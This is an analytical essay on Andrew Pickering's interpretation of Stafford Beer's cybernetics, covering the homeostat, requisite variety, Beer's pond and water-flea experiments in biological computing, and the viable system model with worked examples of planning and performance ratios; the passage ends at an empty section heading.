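# Andrew Pickering on Stafford Beer: the viable system model, biological computing and Project Cybersyn

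## Pickering, Beer and the idea of a science of the unknowable

Stafford Beer (1926–2002) was a British manager and consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations, to companies and governments. He joined the steel industry in 1949, after a year of philosophy and psychology at University College London and five years in the army. At Samuel Fox, a Sheffield subsidiary of United Steel, he set up a group for operations research, the use of mathematics and statistics to find the best way to carry out a task. From 1956 to 1961 he led more than seventy scientific staff for the parent company. He then founded a consulting firm, SIGMA, spent four years at the publisher IPC, and worked as an independent consultant from 1970 until his death. His main legacy is the viable system model, a plan of the functions an organisation needs to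 survive change. He tried to apply the model to the Chilean economy under Salvador Allende.

Andrew Pickering, who tells Beer's life at length in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), began as a particle physicist. He moved into the history and sociology of science, taught for many years at the University of Illinois and joined the University of Exeter in 2007, according to a speaker's biography in Metaphorum's *Cybernetics and the Environmental Crisis*. In *The Mangle of Practice* (1995), he described research as a "dance of agency" in which scientists act, their instruments and materials respond unexpectedly, and the scientists adjust. He published on British cybernetics in 2002 and wrote an article on Beer two years later. *The science of the unknowable* (Pickering, 2004) argues that in all his projects Beer worked out a single view of the world, in which things can always surprise us and nobody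 can master them by knowing more.

### Three classes of system

The phrase "science of the unknowable" is Pickering's. Beer's term was "exceedingly complex system", which he set out in his first book, *Cybernetics and Management* (1959). He classified systems by their complexity and by whether the present state determines the next one (deterministic) or only the odds of each possible next state (probabilistic).

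| | Deterministic | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | window catch, billiards, machine-shop layout | penny tossing, jellyfish movements, statistical quality control |
| Complex | electronic digital computers, planetary systems, automation | stockholding, conditioned reflexes, industrial profitability |
| Exceedingly complex | none | the economy, the brain, the company |

Beer thought scientists could in principle use the existing sciences to know and predict everything in the first two rows. Physics deals with billiard balls, statistics with tossed pennies, and operations research with stockholding and profitability. Operations research had developed during the Second World War through work on problems such as the best search pattern for aircraft hunting U-boats, where planners knew the number, speed and range of the planes and could calculate the rest.

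A company has to survive in a changing environment. Pickering gives an example in a 2022 interview, The Santiago Boys' *Andy Pickering*. If people stop buying what a factory makes, its managers cannot calculate what to do next. Beer assigned such problems, which operations research could not optimise, to cybernetics.

In *The Science of the Unknowable* (2006), a later version of the 2004 article, Pickering calls such systems unknowable in principle. Beer's own wording in 1959 was milder. He wrote that it did not seem reasonable to imagine a full description of the economy, and that indirect studies of the brain were slowly progressing. He also insisted that his three classes shade into one another. All of this is compatible with knowing a great deal about an economy and learning more each year.

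"Unknowable" can mean two things here. In his November talk *Sketches of Another Future*, Pickering (2010) allowed that a system may be too complicated for anyone to understand fully, or that it may keep changing, so that knowledge of it goes out of date. Beer's argument relies more on the second case, in which a firm with perfect records of last year's market could still fail this year.

### The homeostat

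Beer took his model of adaptation from Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and the senior figure among the British cyberneticians. In 1948 Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to imitate how an animal keeps its blood temperature steady while its surroundings vary. Its task was to keep an electric current steady as it ran through a movable needle dipping into a trough of water. One unit did nothing by itself. Ashby wired several together so that the output of each became an input to the others and any disturbance returned to the unit where it had started.

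A unit's circuit changed only when its current went past a preset limit. A relay then tripped and moved a stepping switch on one place, which altered the circuit's resistance or reversed its polarity. Ashby had taken the sequence of resistances from a table of random numbers, so the new setting was not based on any diagnosis of what had gone wrong. If the current was still out of range, the switch moved on again, and this continued until every unit had a setting at which disturbances died away. Ashby called a machine of this kind ultrastable. His colleague Grey Walter, who was less impressed because the machine only kept itself stable, called it *Machina sopora*, roughly "the sleepy machine".

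The homeostat could return to equilibrium only if some combination of its settings worked, though Pickering writes that it would eventually do so whatever anyone did to it. Each unit had 25 settings, so four units together had 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 combinations to try, and every further unit multiplied the number by 25. In the 2022 interview, Pickering reports that Ashby showed a large number of freely interacting parts would need longer than the age of the universe to settle into any order. So a company could not simply be a very big homeostat, and Beer had to look for ways to reduce the number of possibilities.

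He kept the pattern of two units adjusting to each other, which he called "reciprocal vetoing". Suppose unit A's setting keeps its own current within limits, but A's output pushes unit B's current out of range. B's relay trips and B takes a new setting. That changes the current reaching A, which may then go out of range and trip A's relay. Each trip vetoes the pair's joint state, and the vetoes stop when both currents are within limits at the same time. Neither unit controls the other. In the organisations that Beer designed, the two parties would be groups of people at different levels, and the vetoes would be proposals and counterproposals.

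The pattern changes if someone fixes the circuit of one unit, because the other then has to do all the adapting. Pickering pointed out in the 2010 talk that Ashby thought of psychiatric treatment in this one-sided way, with the doctor staying fixed while the patient went through one state after another until something like normality appeared. By contrast, Ashby pictured social planning as planners and public adjusting to each other. Pickering consistently treats Beer's work as this kind of mutual adjustment. Mutual adjustment can still settle into a bad equilibrium, and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson used a pair of homeostats stuck in one to illustrate the deadlocked relationships that he linked to schizophrenia.

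### The law of requisite variety

Variety, in Ashby's vocabulary, is the number of different states a system can take. His law of requisite variety limits what a controller can achieve with a given stock of responses. Suppose that D different disturbances can occur, that the controller has R responses, and that under any single response different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then O, the number of different outcomes, cannot fall below a floor:

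O ≥ D / R

The proof is by counting. By the condition, each response can produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so with R responses, at most R disturbances can lead to that outcome. Accounting for all D disturbances therefore requires at least D / R outcomes.

If a controller has 25 responses, the number of settings on one of Ashby's units, the minimum number of outcomes against 25 disturbances is 25 / 25 = 1. The controller may therefore be able to hold everything to a single outcome, though the law does not guarantee it. Against 50 disturbances the minimum is 50 / 25 = 2. If only one outcome is tolerable, at least 25 of the 50 disturbances will do damage however well the controller chooses. If two outcomes are tolerable, it may still cope. Pickering therefore slightly overstates the law when he writes that a controller can succeed only if it has as much variety as its environment.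 He is more careful in his example, where he writes that a homeostat *might* fail against another with twice as many states.

The condition also matters, because in a thick-walled house a cool night and a cold one may leave the same temperature indoors, and the heating then needs fewer settings than there are kinds of weather. The reference entry *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version that includes a term for this buffering. It uses a logarithmic scale for variety, which turns the division into a subtraction: V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where E stands for the quantities the controller protects and K for the buffering.

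This arithmetic holds even for a controller with a complete list of the disturbances, so it does not depend on the world being unknowable. It also leaves open how the controller finds the right response. But it gave Beer a reason to distrust simple controls. A board with a dozen possible instructions has little hope of coping with a market that can go wrong in a thousand ways, unless something else absorbs most of them.

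### Performance and representation

Pickering argues that most designers of information systems assume a regular world that people can come to know more or less completely. On that assumption, it makes sense to gather data, build an accurate description and steer by it, an approach Pickering calls representation. Beer had complained since the 1950s that firms were using computers merely to replace their paper files, leaving the organisation as it was. He thought the pace of change after the war had made adaptability the priority, and he likened most enterprises to a driver going flat out with both eyes on the rear-view mirror. Pickering calls the alternative performance, which means acting, taking in what comes back, and changing in response. The designer of a performative system does not much care what information flows through it, as long as the organisation ends up fitting its surroundings.

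Pickering holds that these two ways of acting go with two ontologies, or views of what the world is like. He illustrates the knowable world with the orrery, the clockwork model of the solar system, and the unknowable one with the homeostat, which contains no picture of the units around it. He makes the same distinction between Ashby's model of the brain and symbolic AI, the later attempt to build machines that reason with explicit symbols. In the 2022 interview, he says that a conventional robot forms a representation of the world and bases its actions on it.

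The setting at which a homeostat comes to rest fits the units around it and, in a weak sense, carries information about them. Pickering's contrast still holds, because nobody put that information there and no part of the machine reads it before acting.

The contrast between performance and representation is harder to maintain for organisations, because the people who run them use models all the time. Pickering (2025) offers a partial answer in *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene*. His main example is the Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River, where engineers release artificial floods, watch what happens to the sandbanks downstream, and alter the next flood accordingly. They also use scientific models, which Pickering treats as guides to revise or throw away, and he cites Beer's remark that plans should be "continuously aborting". On this version, performance and representation are compatible,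 and people use the results of performance to decide which representations to keep. This claim is weaker than the one about homeostats and robots, but much more believable when applied to a steelworks.

### The reading as history

Beer never described his work in these terms. At a Cybernetics Society meeting in Loughborough in the summer of 2025, Pickering said that no cybernetician had told this story explicitly (*Pickering's Cybernetics*, 2025). The people he studied never used the word "ontology", though he thinks Beer came close with his idea of exceedingly complex systems. Pickering had looked for a common essence in their writings, which he now calls a mistake. In retrospect, he said, he "made up" his own story of what they shared, and it covers only some of their work. He had already told the audience of his 2010 talk that his account had "a creative element" and that he had "gone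 native" among the cyberneticians.

The missing word is a minor problem by itself, because historians often need concepts that their subjects lacked. A more serious problem is that Pickering may have picked out the projects that display an ontology of unknowability, in which case their agreement cannot show that cybernetics as a whole rested on it. He had also arrived at much the same ontology in 1995, from his work on physics, and he notes the similarity himself. His claim about Beer is easier to test than his claim about the field, because the 2004 article covers all of Beer's projects and a reader can check them one at a time.

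Reviewers of *The Cybernetic Brain* questioned its selection of material in different ways. Pangaro (2021), in *Sketches of a Needed Future*, admired the book as a deep synthesis but asked whether six British figures and an action-oriented ontology fairly represent the field. He also noted the lack of theory and of second-order cybernetics, the branch that counts the observer as part of the system under study. Pickering replied indirectly in a 2025 talk, saying that this branch lacks "sparkle" and complaining that since the 1970s cyberneticians have drifted towards purely human topics and dropped the machines. His comments explain why he made the selection, but they don't show that it is representative.

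The reviewer in *Cybernetics in Action* called the philosophical emphasis original and valuable, but doubted a strict opposition between representation and performance because there is rationality in doing. Computing is a hard case for that opposition, since a program is both notation and something that runs, yet the book largely leaves out computer science. The reviewer also found "ontology" vague. Pickering seems to mean a way of dealing with things more than a theory of what exists, and he relies mostly on examples to show how it differs from epistemology, the theory of knowledge. This matters for Beer because the 1959 passage is about what anyone can describe, which is a point about knowledge. The passage is much better evidence for the modest claim that Beer wanted managers to prepare for surprise than for the claim that he held a distinctive view of being.

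Other critics complained about what Pickering had left out. In *Is the Network a Brain?*, a largely favourable review, Goodwin relays three objections from the historian of economics Philip Mirowski. Mirowski objected that Pickering ignored the resemblance between Beer and Friedrich Hayek, the economist who defended markets as a way of using knowledge that no planner could collect. He also said that Pickering neglected the computer as the symbol of cybernetic thinking. Finally, he pointed out that the US Office of Naval Research had spent fifteen years funding the supposedly anti-establishment Gordon Pask, who worked with Beer on experiments using ponds as controllers. Goodwin checked the first point and found Hayek in neither the index nor the references. He also notes that the writer Evgeny Morozov reportedly thought the book "awful".

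In a 2022 interview, Morozov raised the Hayek question with Pickering, asking whether the market might be such a cybernetic system. Pickering answered that a market is fixed, works with a fixed picture of what people are like, and leaves no room for experiment. But Hayek described competition as a procedure for discovering what nobody yet knows, so Pickering was assuming the point in dispute.

Pickering had already responded to the point about the military connection in the book. He dismissed the argument from wartime origins as a "doctrine of original sin", arguing that the circumstances in which a science begins do not taint it forever. This addresses the origins but hardly addresses the fifteen years of later funding. He also made a point of rebutting the older charge that cybernetics is a science of control in the policing sense, by presenting it as exploration of the unknown.

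## The cybernetic factory and biological computing, 1954–1962

In 1953 and 1954 Beer published two papers on measuring productivity at Samuel Fox so that managers and customers could forecast how long a job would take. At the end of the second, he wrote that cybernetics might make "a fully mechanized form of control" possible if someone could model a whole steelworks.

Beer described what he had in mind in June 1960, at a University of Illinois symposium on self-organisation at Allerton Park. American industry was then excited about the automatic or "lights-out" factory, in which machines would control other machines and pass materials from one operation to the next without human help. Beer thought this factory was not automatic enough. He compared it to a "spinal dog", a dog whose nervous system has been surgically cut off from the higher parts of its brain, so that it keeps its reflexes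 but cannot learn. The automatic factory would also have reflexes, but a change in the market could wipe it out because it was designed so closely around one set of conditions. A few managers would remain at the top to do the thinking, but they would be in touch with the rest of the factory only occasionally, and Beer doubted that an animal with so loose a connection between brain and body would survive.

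Beer wanted to build the missing brain and let it run the company, with survival as the test of success. Managers would then move up a level and decide which of these self-running factories to encourage and which to let die. Beer called this "eugenics", a word Pickering calls provocative "to say the least" in *The Cybernetic Brain*. The economist Friedrich Hayek, whom Pickering's critics accuse him of ignoring, was in the audience. According to Hancock's *Spontaneity and Control* (2024), Beer noted in his diary that Hayek thought the approach a revelation.

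### The T-, U- and V-machines

Beer's design had three main parts. The T-machine would serve as the factory's senses, finding patterns in figures on orders, supplies, finance, stocks and output, much as the brain picks out a familiar shape from a mass of sensations. The V-machine would turn decisions into instructions, such as to buy steel or run a particular operation. The U-machine, the adaptive brain, would sit between them. Beer imagined it as some relative of Ashby's homeostat.

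If orders fall, the T-machine registers the change, which has put the environment in a state the firm cannot tolerate for long. The U-machine responds by rearranging itself, so that the V-machine issues different instructions. These alter the firm's stocks, cash and output, which the T-machine also registers. The U-machine keeps rearranging itself until both the firm and its environment are in acceptable states. This process is reciprocal vetoing, with the firm and its environment in place of the two homeostats.

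### The trial at Templeborough

Beer reported some progress at the Templeborough Rolling Mills, a division of United Steel that made steel rods. His researchers sorted the data into nineteen kinds, which he called "sensations", from tons bought to tons requested. They combined these into twelve measures, six for the company and six for its environment, each based on ratios of expected to actual behaviour. Staff calculated the twelve figures every day and plotted them on boards in an operations room for the managers.

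The measures included a correction that Beer had been using for ten years. He held that no model of an exceedingly complex system could be adequate, so he kept a running score of each model's accuracy and used it to adjust the next prediction. If, for example, a model forecast 100 tons and the mill had lately been producing 90% of what the model forecast, the corrected figure would be 90 tons. That one weighting covered everything the analysts had missed, including their own arithmetic errors, and nobody had to identify any of it. Pickering presents this as a way of handling the unknown. It is a sensible one, but it works only while next month's errors resemble last month's.

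| Machine | Its job | What did the job at Templeborough in 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| T | Sense the state of firm and environment | Clerks, following procedures that operations researchers had written |
| U | Search for a state that suits both | The mill's managers |
| V | Turn decisions into instructions | No machine; Beer argued that a V-machine was a T-machine in reverse, and so could be built |

Beer had therefore built none of the three machines. When he and Pickering say that he "simulated" a cybernetic factory, they mean that people did by hand what the machines would one day do. The mill had a good daily reporting system, and its managers read the reports. Beer also plotted a year of the figures, called the result an encephalogram of the firm, and hoped to find rhythms in it like those of the brain. Pickering knows of nobody who took this idea further and thinks it was a red herring.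 Measurement and statistics worked at Templeborough, but they belonged to the operations research that Beer was trying to get beyond. The managers still did the job of the U-machine, which was the cybernetic part.

### The search for a living controller

Beer ended his 1960 talk by promising a decision soon on the "actual hardware (or colloid, or protein)" for the first U-machine. He was serious about protein. Ashby's homeostat imitated an adaptive organism, and Beer reasoned that the world was already full of real ones. In the second half of the 1950s, he had surveyed a huge range of natural systems in search of one he could use.

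Beer had engineering as well as philosophical reasons for this. In a passage reprinted in Interconnected's *Filtered for water in history* (2018), he says that a self-organising system has little virtue if somebody has to design its circuits in detail, and that fixed circuits are a liability anyway. Digital computers were also extremely expensive. His 1962 progress note describes what he tried instead.

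In one case the living system was a group of young children, presumably his own. Beer trained them to solve simultaneous equations without teaching them any of the mathematics. He gave them positive or negative feedback on their attempts, and they learned to produce correct answers. This was an easy case because the trainer could check every answer by substituting it into the equations, whereas a proposal to cut steel output by a tenth can't be checked that way.

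Beer then thought about playing the same game with mice, using cheese as the reward. He imagined "languages" for connecting the animals, made of ladders, see-saws and cages joined by pulleys. He also considered rats, pigeons, bees, ants and termites. None of these machines was built.

Beer experimented on *Daphnia* (water fleas), freshwater crustaceans a few millimetres long. He mixed iron filings with the dead leaves in their tank, and the animals swallowed enough iron to respond to a magnetic field. Electromagnets provided the input, and their strength was to follow the variables that Beer wanted the colony to respond to. For the output, he planned to read changes in the tank's electrical characteristics as the colony adapted. But the animals excreted the iron, as Hancock explains, and the water filled with tiny magnets. Any organisation that had begun to form in the colony collapsed.

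Beer next worked with *Euglena*, a light-sensitive, single-celled organism. A lamp supplied the input, and a photocell measured how much light the culture absorbed. Beer drew a scheme in which the reading from one culture would brighten or dim the lamp shining on another, so that the two could adapt to each other like a pair of homeostats. But the cultures were very hard to keep going, and the organisms tended to "lie doggo", or stay still. Beer tried and failed to isolate a more active strain, and he suspected that a pure culture was not ecologically stable.

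A Dr Gilbert, who had been trying to improve the cultures, suggested using a whole pond. Beer filled a large tank with samples from ponds in Derbyshire and Surrey. It held *Hydra*, *Cyclops*, *Daphnia*, a leech and many micro-organisms. Four lights with finely adjustable brightness provided the input, and photocells with amplifiers elsewhere in the tank provided the output. After a year he could report only that he tinkered with it "from time to time in the middle of the night". Beer never got the pond to respond to a factory in any useful way, and the work stopped soon afterwards.

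In a popular book of 1986, Beer cheerfully recalled that a biological computer in 1950s England had taken four hours to solve an equation that a bright schoolchild could solve in four minutes. He wrote that the computer's time had not yet come.

The experiments that went furthest used metal threads instead of organisms. In 1958, in Gordon Pask's London flat, Beer and Pask passed a current between electrodes in a cell filled with a solution containing iron. Threads of metal grew between the electrodes, and each thread changed the electrical conditions for the others. Many dissolved again, but some merged into structures that could survive a disturbance. To disturb the cell, Beer and Pask hung a microphone out of the window and played the traffic noise loudly next to it. In his interview with The Santiago Boys, Pickering explains that they rewarded the cell when it did something interesting,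 which encouraged the threads to grow in that direction. Pask wrote, "We have made an ear," because this training had led the cell to respond to different frequencies of sound, an ability nobody had built into it.

### Performance without the detour

Pickering argues that Beer did, in one sense, think his local pond was cleverer than he was. A pond cannot reason, but it survives changes in its surroundings that nobody has foreseen. Pickering compares it with the human body, which keeps its temperature nearly constant whatever a person eats or does. If people had to control consciously everything that affects their body temperature, they would probably soon die. Beer thought that managers faced problems of this kind in markets, and he hoped to hand these problems to a system that could cope with them without understanding them.

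Pickering describes several detours in managing a factory by digital computer. The state of the factory has to be turned into symbols, which the computer manipulates before somebody turns the result back into action. An engineer also has to design the computer, which Beer particularly wanted to avoid ("We have got to design the damn thing"). The engineer can do so only because earlier scientists spent centuries learning to control matter, down to the arrangement of chemical elements on a chip. Pickering thinks Beer was betting that some piece of nature could already do the job.

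Beer defended the shortcut at Allerton Park. Computers, he complained, were preoccupied with making every intermediate answer available for printing. One of Pask's dishes might in effect be inverting a matrix of order 20,000 for about ten cents. Nobody could read the answer, but a controller does not need to read it, only to use it, so "why ever digitise it?" (If nobody can read the answer, nobody can check the claim about the matrix either.)

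In *Beyond design*, Pickering (2008) connects this work with the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. He distinguishes a modern paradigm in science and technology, which Heidegger despised, from a cybernetic one that Heidegger "might have approved of". "Enframing" is Heidegger's word for treating nature as a stock of resources for human projects and forcing it to fit a plan made in advance. Pickering uses "revealing" to mean finding out what the world has to offer and working with that. His 2025 essay prefers the term "poiesis", which makes a clearer contrast because Heidegger's own essay treats enframing as one kind of revealing. Pickering's example of enframing is a computer chip, because a chip that departs from the plan is junk. Beer, by contrast, was exploring what mice, water fleas and ponds could do.

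Pickering raises the objection that Beer did have a plan, which was to replace the factory's managers. He replies that the pond was never meant to be an identical substitute for a manager. Pask expected a biological controller to have its own management style, and people would have to find out what that was and whether they could live with it.

This reply fits Pask's cells quite well but Beer's experiments on animals badly. Beer fed iron to water fleas so that they would respond to his magnets, and when his *Euglena* kept still he looked for a strain that moved. A culture that did not respond was as useless to him as a faulty chip is to an engineer. Even in the passage Pickering quotes to show Beer's faith in lively matter, Beer says its variety "has to be constrained". The pond is Pickering's best case, because Beer left it to organise itself, but it is also the case where the least happened.

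The detour argument also has a problem. *The Cybernetic Brain* presents the biological computers as "dispensing entirely with representation", but in Beer's design only the pond, which would have sat between the T-machine and the V-machine, would have avoided symbols. Before a fall in orders could affect the water, somebody would have had to count the orders, reduce them to a figure and decide which lamp to dim. At the other end, somebody would have needed a rule for which photocell reading meant "buy less steel".

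### Bad luck or a bad principle?

Pickering wrote in his essay on the unknowable that the research foundered because Beer could not usefully couple to any biological system of high enough variety, and "not on any point of principle". In the book he adds a social explanation. Beer described the work as a spare-time activity and wished for an endowed project to pay for it. His daughter Vanilla remembers weekend walks to collect water from local ponds. Tinkering with tanks did not look like operations research, and biologists had no interest in running factories, so the work did not fit into either field. Pickering compares this with electronic computing, which he thinks would also have made little progress if only a few amateurs had worked on it in their spare time.

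The comparison is fair, but the evidence behind it is thin. Pickering admits he does not know whether Beer ever asked United Steel or SIGMA's sponsors for money. Industry also showed some interest. Hancock found that IBM, RCA and the National Cash Register Company, among others, wrote to the Illinois laboratory for the text of Beer's talk, though requesting a paper is very different from funding his pond experiments. With a proper budget Beer might well have bred livelier *Euglena*, but he would still have had to work out what they were supposed to keep stable.

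Beer wanted a pond because it has so much variety, but the factory can use only the variety that gets out of the tank. If there were two photocells and the V-machine could distinguish ten levels of light on each, the pond could produce only 10 × 10 = 100 distinguishable signals at any moment, however many millions of organisms it held. Having enough possible responses also does not help unless something selects the right one, which nothing in a roulette wheel does, although it has variety too.

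In a homeostat, the current through the needle does the selecting. The U-machine needed an equivalent measure of the company's health, which Pickering acknowledges Beer had not yet defined. Pickering suggests profitability, just to make the idea concrete. Beer's official criterion was survival, but once a firm has failed to survive, it is too late to adjust. A doctor in the audience at Allerton Park asked more bluntly, if the brain cared only about survival, "does it want to be evil or good?"

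Without such a quantity, there is no reason why a state that suits the pond should suit the factory. If bright lamps stand for plentiful orders and orders collapse, the lamps dim, much of the algae dies, the animals that feed on it become scarcer, and the pond eventually settles into a stable state with less life in it. The pond has adapted well. The photocells now give a steady reading, and the V-machine keeps issuing whatever instructions that reading stands for while the mill goes bankrupt. Nothing vetoes this state, because the bankruptcy does not disturb the pond. Pickering's comparison with body temperature fails for the same reason. Bodies regulate temperature well because natural selection removed those that did it badly, but ponds have never been selected for keeping a steelworks in business.

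A designer could try to repair this by making the lamps flicker unpredictably when profits fell below some limit and keeping them steady otherwise. The pond could not then easily settle while profits were low, which is how a homeostat works. But the flicker might just kill the algae without the pond adapting at all. Either way, the designer would first have to choose profits as the measure, set the limit, and know enough pond biology to pick a flicker that disturbs the pond without killing everything in it.

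Pickering came close to this point in 2022, when he told The Santiago Boys that the hardest part was finding variables that the pond could "care about", which required a deep understanding of both the factory and the pond. This is a bigger concession than he makes it sound. A living controller was attractive because nobody would need to understand it or the firm in any depth. If connecting the two requires that understanding, then most of the work Beer hoped to avoid has to be done before the pond can control anything.

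So the failure was at least partly one of principle. Living matter might still be able to control a factory, and Pask's ear suggests that matter can acquire a useful skill when somebody knows which responses to reward. But coupling, which Pickering calls a practical problem, includes deciding what counts as a healthy firm (a large part of a manager's job) and making the controller's own stability depend on the firm's health.

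Later researchers have made the coupling much easier. *Cybernetic dreams*, an online essay on the pond, compares Beer's idea with reservoir computing, in which researchers leave a complex system as it is, feed signals into it and train only the connections that carry signals in and out. Almost any system with rich enough behaviour will do. In 2017 Du and colleagues used 88 memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the currents that have passed through them, to recognise handwritten digits, and a 2019 review by Tanaka and colleagues covers proposals to use living cells in the same way. Reservoir computing would have spared Beer much of his trouble with lamps and photocells. But researchers train a system to recognise digits with examples for which they already know the right answer, and no such examples exist for what Beer wanted his pond to handle, which was market conditions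 that had not yet occurred.

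## The viable system model, from the 1960s

When the pond experiments stopped in the early 1960s, Beer still wanted to build an adaptive company, but he no longer hoped to do without its managers. At Templeborough, managers had stood in for the missing U-machine, and Beer now made that role permanent. He wanted computers to collect and process as much information as they could, with people at the points in the flow of information where he had once hoped to put a pond.

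Beer also began to use nature as a pattern instead of a source of parts. Animals survive in changing surroundings, so he used the human nervous system as a guide to organising anything that must do the same. The result was the viable system model (VSM), in which "viable" means capable of independent existence. An earlier version used set theory to match a model of the brain to a company that made steel rods. People found it hard to follow, as Beer (2002) recalls in *Viable System Model*, so he rewrote it in the vocabulary of nerves and organs. He published this version in *Brain of the Firm* in 1972 and enlarged it in 1981.

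### Five systems in one company

The VSM splits the running of a company into five systems. In an example company with four subsidiaries, A rolls steel rod and supplies it to the other three. B makes wire, C makes springs, and D makes bolts.

| System | Job | Counterpart in the body | Main links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run each subsidiary from day to day | Limbs and organs, with their reflexes | Its own market, the other subsidiaries, Systems 2 and 3 |
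| 2 | Stop the subsidiaries from upsetting one another | Sympathetic nervous system | All the subsidiaries, System 3 |
| 3 | Manage the subsidiaries as a group in the present | Pons and medulla | Systems 1, 2 and 4 |
| 4 | Watch the outside world and plan ahead | Diencephalon and ganglia | The outside world, Systems 3 and 5 |
| 5 | Decide policy | Cortex | System 4, and the chain of command down to System 1 |

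Beer wanted head office to let subsidiaries regulate themselves, much as a heart speeds up and slows down without conscious thought. The managers of subsidiary C compare its output with the agreed plan and correct any deviation themselves. This reduces the number of possibilities, which had made one huge homeostat unworkable. If each of four subsidiaries were a homeostat unit with 25 settings, head office would face 390,625 combinations if it tried to set them all together. If each subsidiary could settle alone, they would have at most 4 × 25 = 100 settings to try between them.

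They can't settle entirely on their own, because three of them depend on A's rod. Beer describes what tends to happen when a supplier like A has a fault. Its managers may say nothing, or offer something like "We are having a bit of trouble in the annealing, old man." The others can't tell how late the material will be, so they build up stocks. The finance department sees money tied up in them and intervenes, managers stop trusting one another, and the whole company begins to oscillate. System 2 is supposed to prevent this by automatically sending the change in A's productivity to B, C and D, as a number, so they can adjust their schedules. It also informs System 3.

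System 3 is roughly an operations research group with authority. It has models of all four subsidiaries, so it can see when C needs rod more urgently than B, and it can overrule B. Beer accepted that it might have to ask a subsidiary to close for the sake of the others. He saw that this exposed a weakness in his model, because the organs of a company, unlike those of a body, are conscious. A heart with "a little mind of its own" would soon suspect the liver and kidneys of treachery, and the heads of subsidiaries often behave like that when they feel threatened.

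System 4 deals with matters such as national economic policy, the price of money and market research. Beer imagined it as a room, based on wartime operations rooms and NASA's mission control in Houston. Screens would show the state of the firm and its surroundings, and managers could turn a knob to project the effect of, say, spending more on plant. Senior staff would hold their formal meetings there and use it as a club the rest of the time. Nobody could bring in paper. System 5, the directors, would leave survival to the other four systems and think about what the company should do beyond surviving.

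### Agreeing on a plan

Systems 3 and 4 have to agree on a plan by reciprocal vetoing. Suppose A can roll at most 1,050 tons of rod a week and now rolls 1,000, of which B takes 500, C 300 and D 200. System 4 expects a carmaker to order many more springs, and proposes that C grow by 40%. C would then need 420 tons, which would bring the total to 1,120. System 3 runs this through its model of the four subsidiaries, finds that A would be 70 tons short, and rejects the plan. It offers to raise C to 350 tons, the most that A can supply without taking rod from B or D.

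System 4 tries the smaller figure in its projections. The carmaker will want at least 390 tons' worth of springs, or it will go to a competitor. System 4 therefore rejects the offer and suggests that C use 390 tons and the company buy 40 tons of rod elsewhere. System 3 checks the cost of the outside rod and agrees.

Each rejection here comes with a reason, which is why the third proposal succeeds, whereas a homeostat would have tried settings at random until one worked. In *The Cybernetic Brain*, Pickering describes a veto as an invitation to make a new proposal, and so a way for each side to learn what the other has to offer. But both sides have been consulting models throughout. If A can really manage only 1,000 tons, Systems 3 and 4 will agree on a plan that fails, and they will discover the error when the rod runs out.

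### Recursion

Each subsidiary has to survive in its own market, so Beer argued that each must also contain all five systems. Subsidiary C's System 1 consists of its workshops, and its own System 3 balances them. The company itself is part of the System 1 of its industry or of the national economy.

In a seminar recorded in *Stafford Beer On Managerial Cybernetics*, Beer explains this with the armed forces. The army, navy and air force make up the System 1 of national defence. Beer imagines the army's commander, who thinks of himself as "the big shot", objecting to being put in a little box. Beer answers by moving down a level and treating the army as the whole, with infantry, tanks, artillery and engineers in the boxes.

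Beer complained that managers rarely accept that the levels above and below theirs have exactly the same structure. The head of C runs one viable system, belongs to the System 1 of another, and may also sit on the company's board. Beer thought most confusion in management might come from people losing track of which role somebody was playing.

Beer eventually extended recursion beyond the economy. In *Beyond Dispute* (1994), he listed nine levels from the neuron to the cosmos and connected some of them with the chakras, the body's spiritual centres in the tantric yoga he practised and taught. He had kept such ideas out of his earlier management books, and many of his followers ignore them. Pickering treats them as continuous with the management theory. He describes the VSM's levels as the medieval Great Chain of Being, "sawn off before the angels appear", though he admits that cybernetics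 has no integral connection with that idea. The continuity therefore lies mainly in Beer's own thinking, and a company can use the model without sharing his religion.

### Ratios and alarms

Firms usually compare unlike subsidiaries in terms of money. Beer thought managers could not foresee trouble from cost figures, because a company's staff and reputation can be run down well before the damage shows in the accounts. He proposed measuring achievement at three levels. Actuality is what a unit manages to do now. Capability is what it could do now, with the same resources and constraints, if its people "really worked at it". Potentiality is what it ought to be doing by developing its resources and removing constraints, within what people already know to be feasible.

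Suppose D makes 60,000 bolts a day, could make 80,000 with its present plant and staff, and could make 100,000 with investment.

| Ratio | Definition | Value for D |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | actuality / capability | 60 / 80 = 0.75 |
| Latency | capability / potentiality | 80 / 100 = 0.8 |
| Performance | actuality / potentiality | 60 / 100 = 0.6 |

Performance is also the product of the other two, 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Where less is better, as with the hours a job takes, Beer inverted the fractions.

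The ratios can expose irresponsible cost-cutters, whom Beer particularly disliked. Suppose a new head of D sacks the maintenance crew, and capability falls to 64,000 while output, for the moment, stays at 60,000. Productivity rises from 0.75 to about 0.94 and costs fall, so the manager looks successful, but latency has dropped from 0.8 to 0.64. This shows up only if someone measures capability again after the sackings. If the manager keeps the old figure of 80,000 on the books, productivity stays at 0.75 and latency at 0.8, which hides the damage. Beer expected "severe arguments" about capability and potentiality, and wanted to stop people changing the agreed figures arbitrarily.

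A computer in each subsidiary would monitor the ratios. It would group activities with similar scores, store the normal range for each group, and ignore readings within that range. If D's productivity normally lies between 0.70 and 0.80, a fall in output to 58,000 gives 58 / 80 = 0.725, so the computer reports nothing. If a machine breaks and output falls to 48,000, productivity is 0.60. The computer alerts D's managers, and System 2 passes the change on to the other subsidiaries.

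D's managers then have an agreed time to fix the problem, say three days. If output has recovered only to 52,000 by then, productivity is 0.65, which is still out of range, and the alert goes up to System 3 even if the managers object. Beer called this kind of alert algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. It signals only that something is wrong, and people have to find out why. System 3 might send engineers or move orders elsewhere. If the problem persists, the alert can go on to System 4, where Beer pictured flashing red lights and bells, and finally to System 5.

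*The Cybernetic Brain* is inconsistent about how automatic this is. In one place System 3 decides which alerts to pass on, and in another all alerts go up unfiltered once the time runs out. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer also describes a human version, in which people in System 1 appeal directly to people in System 5 and staff in System 4 screen the appeals. The difference matters because anyone who screens alerts can also suppress them.

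### Models and goals

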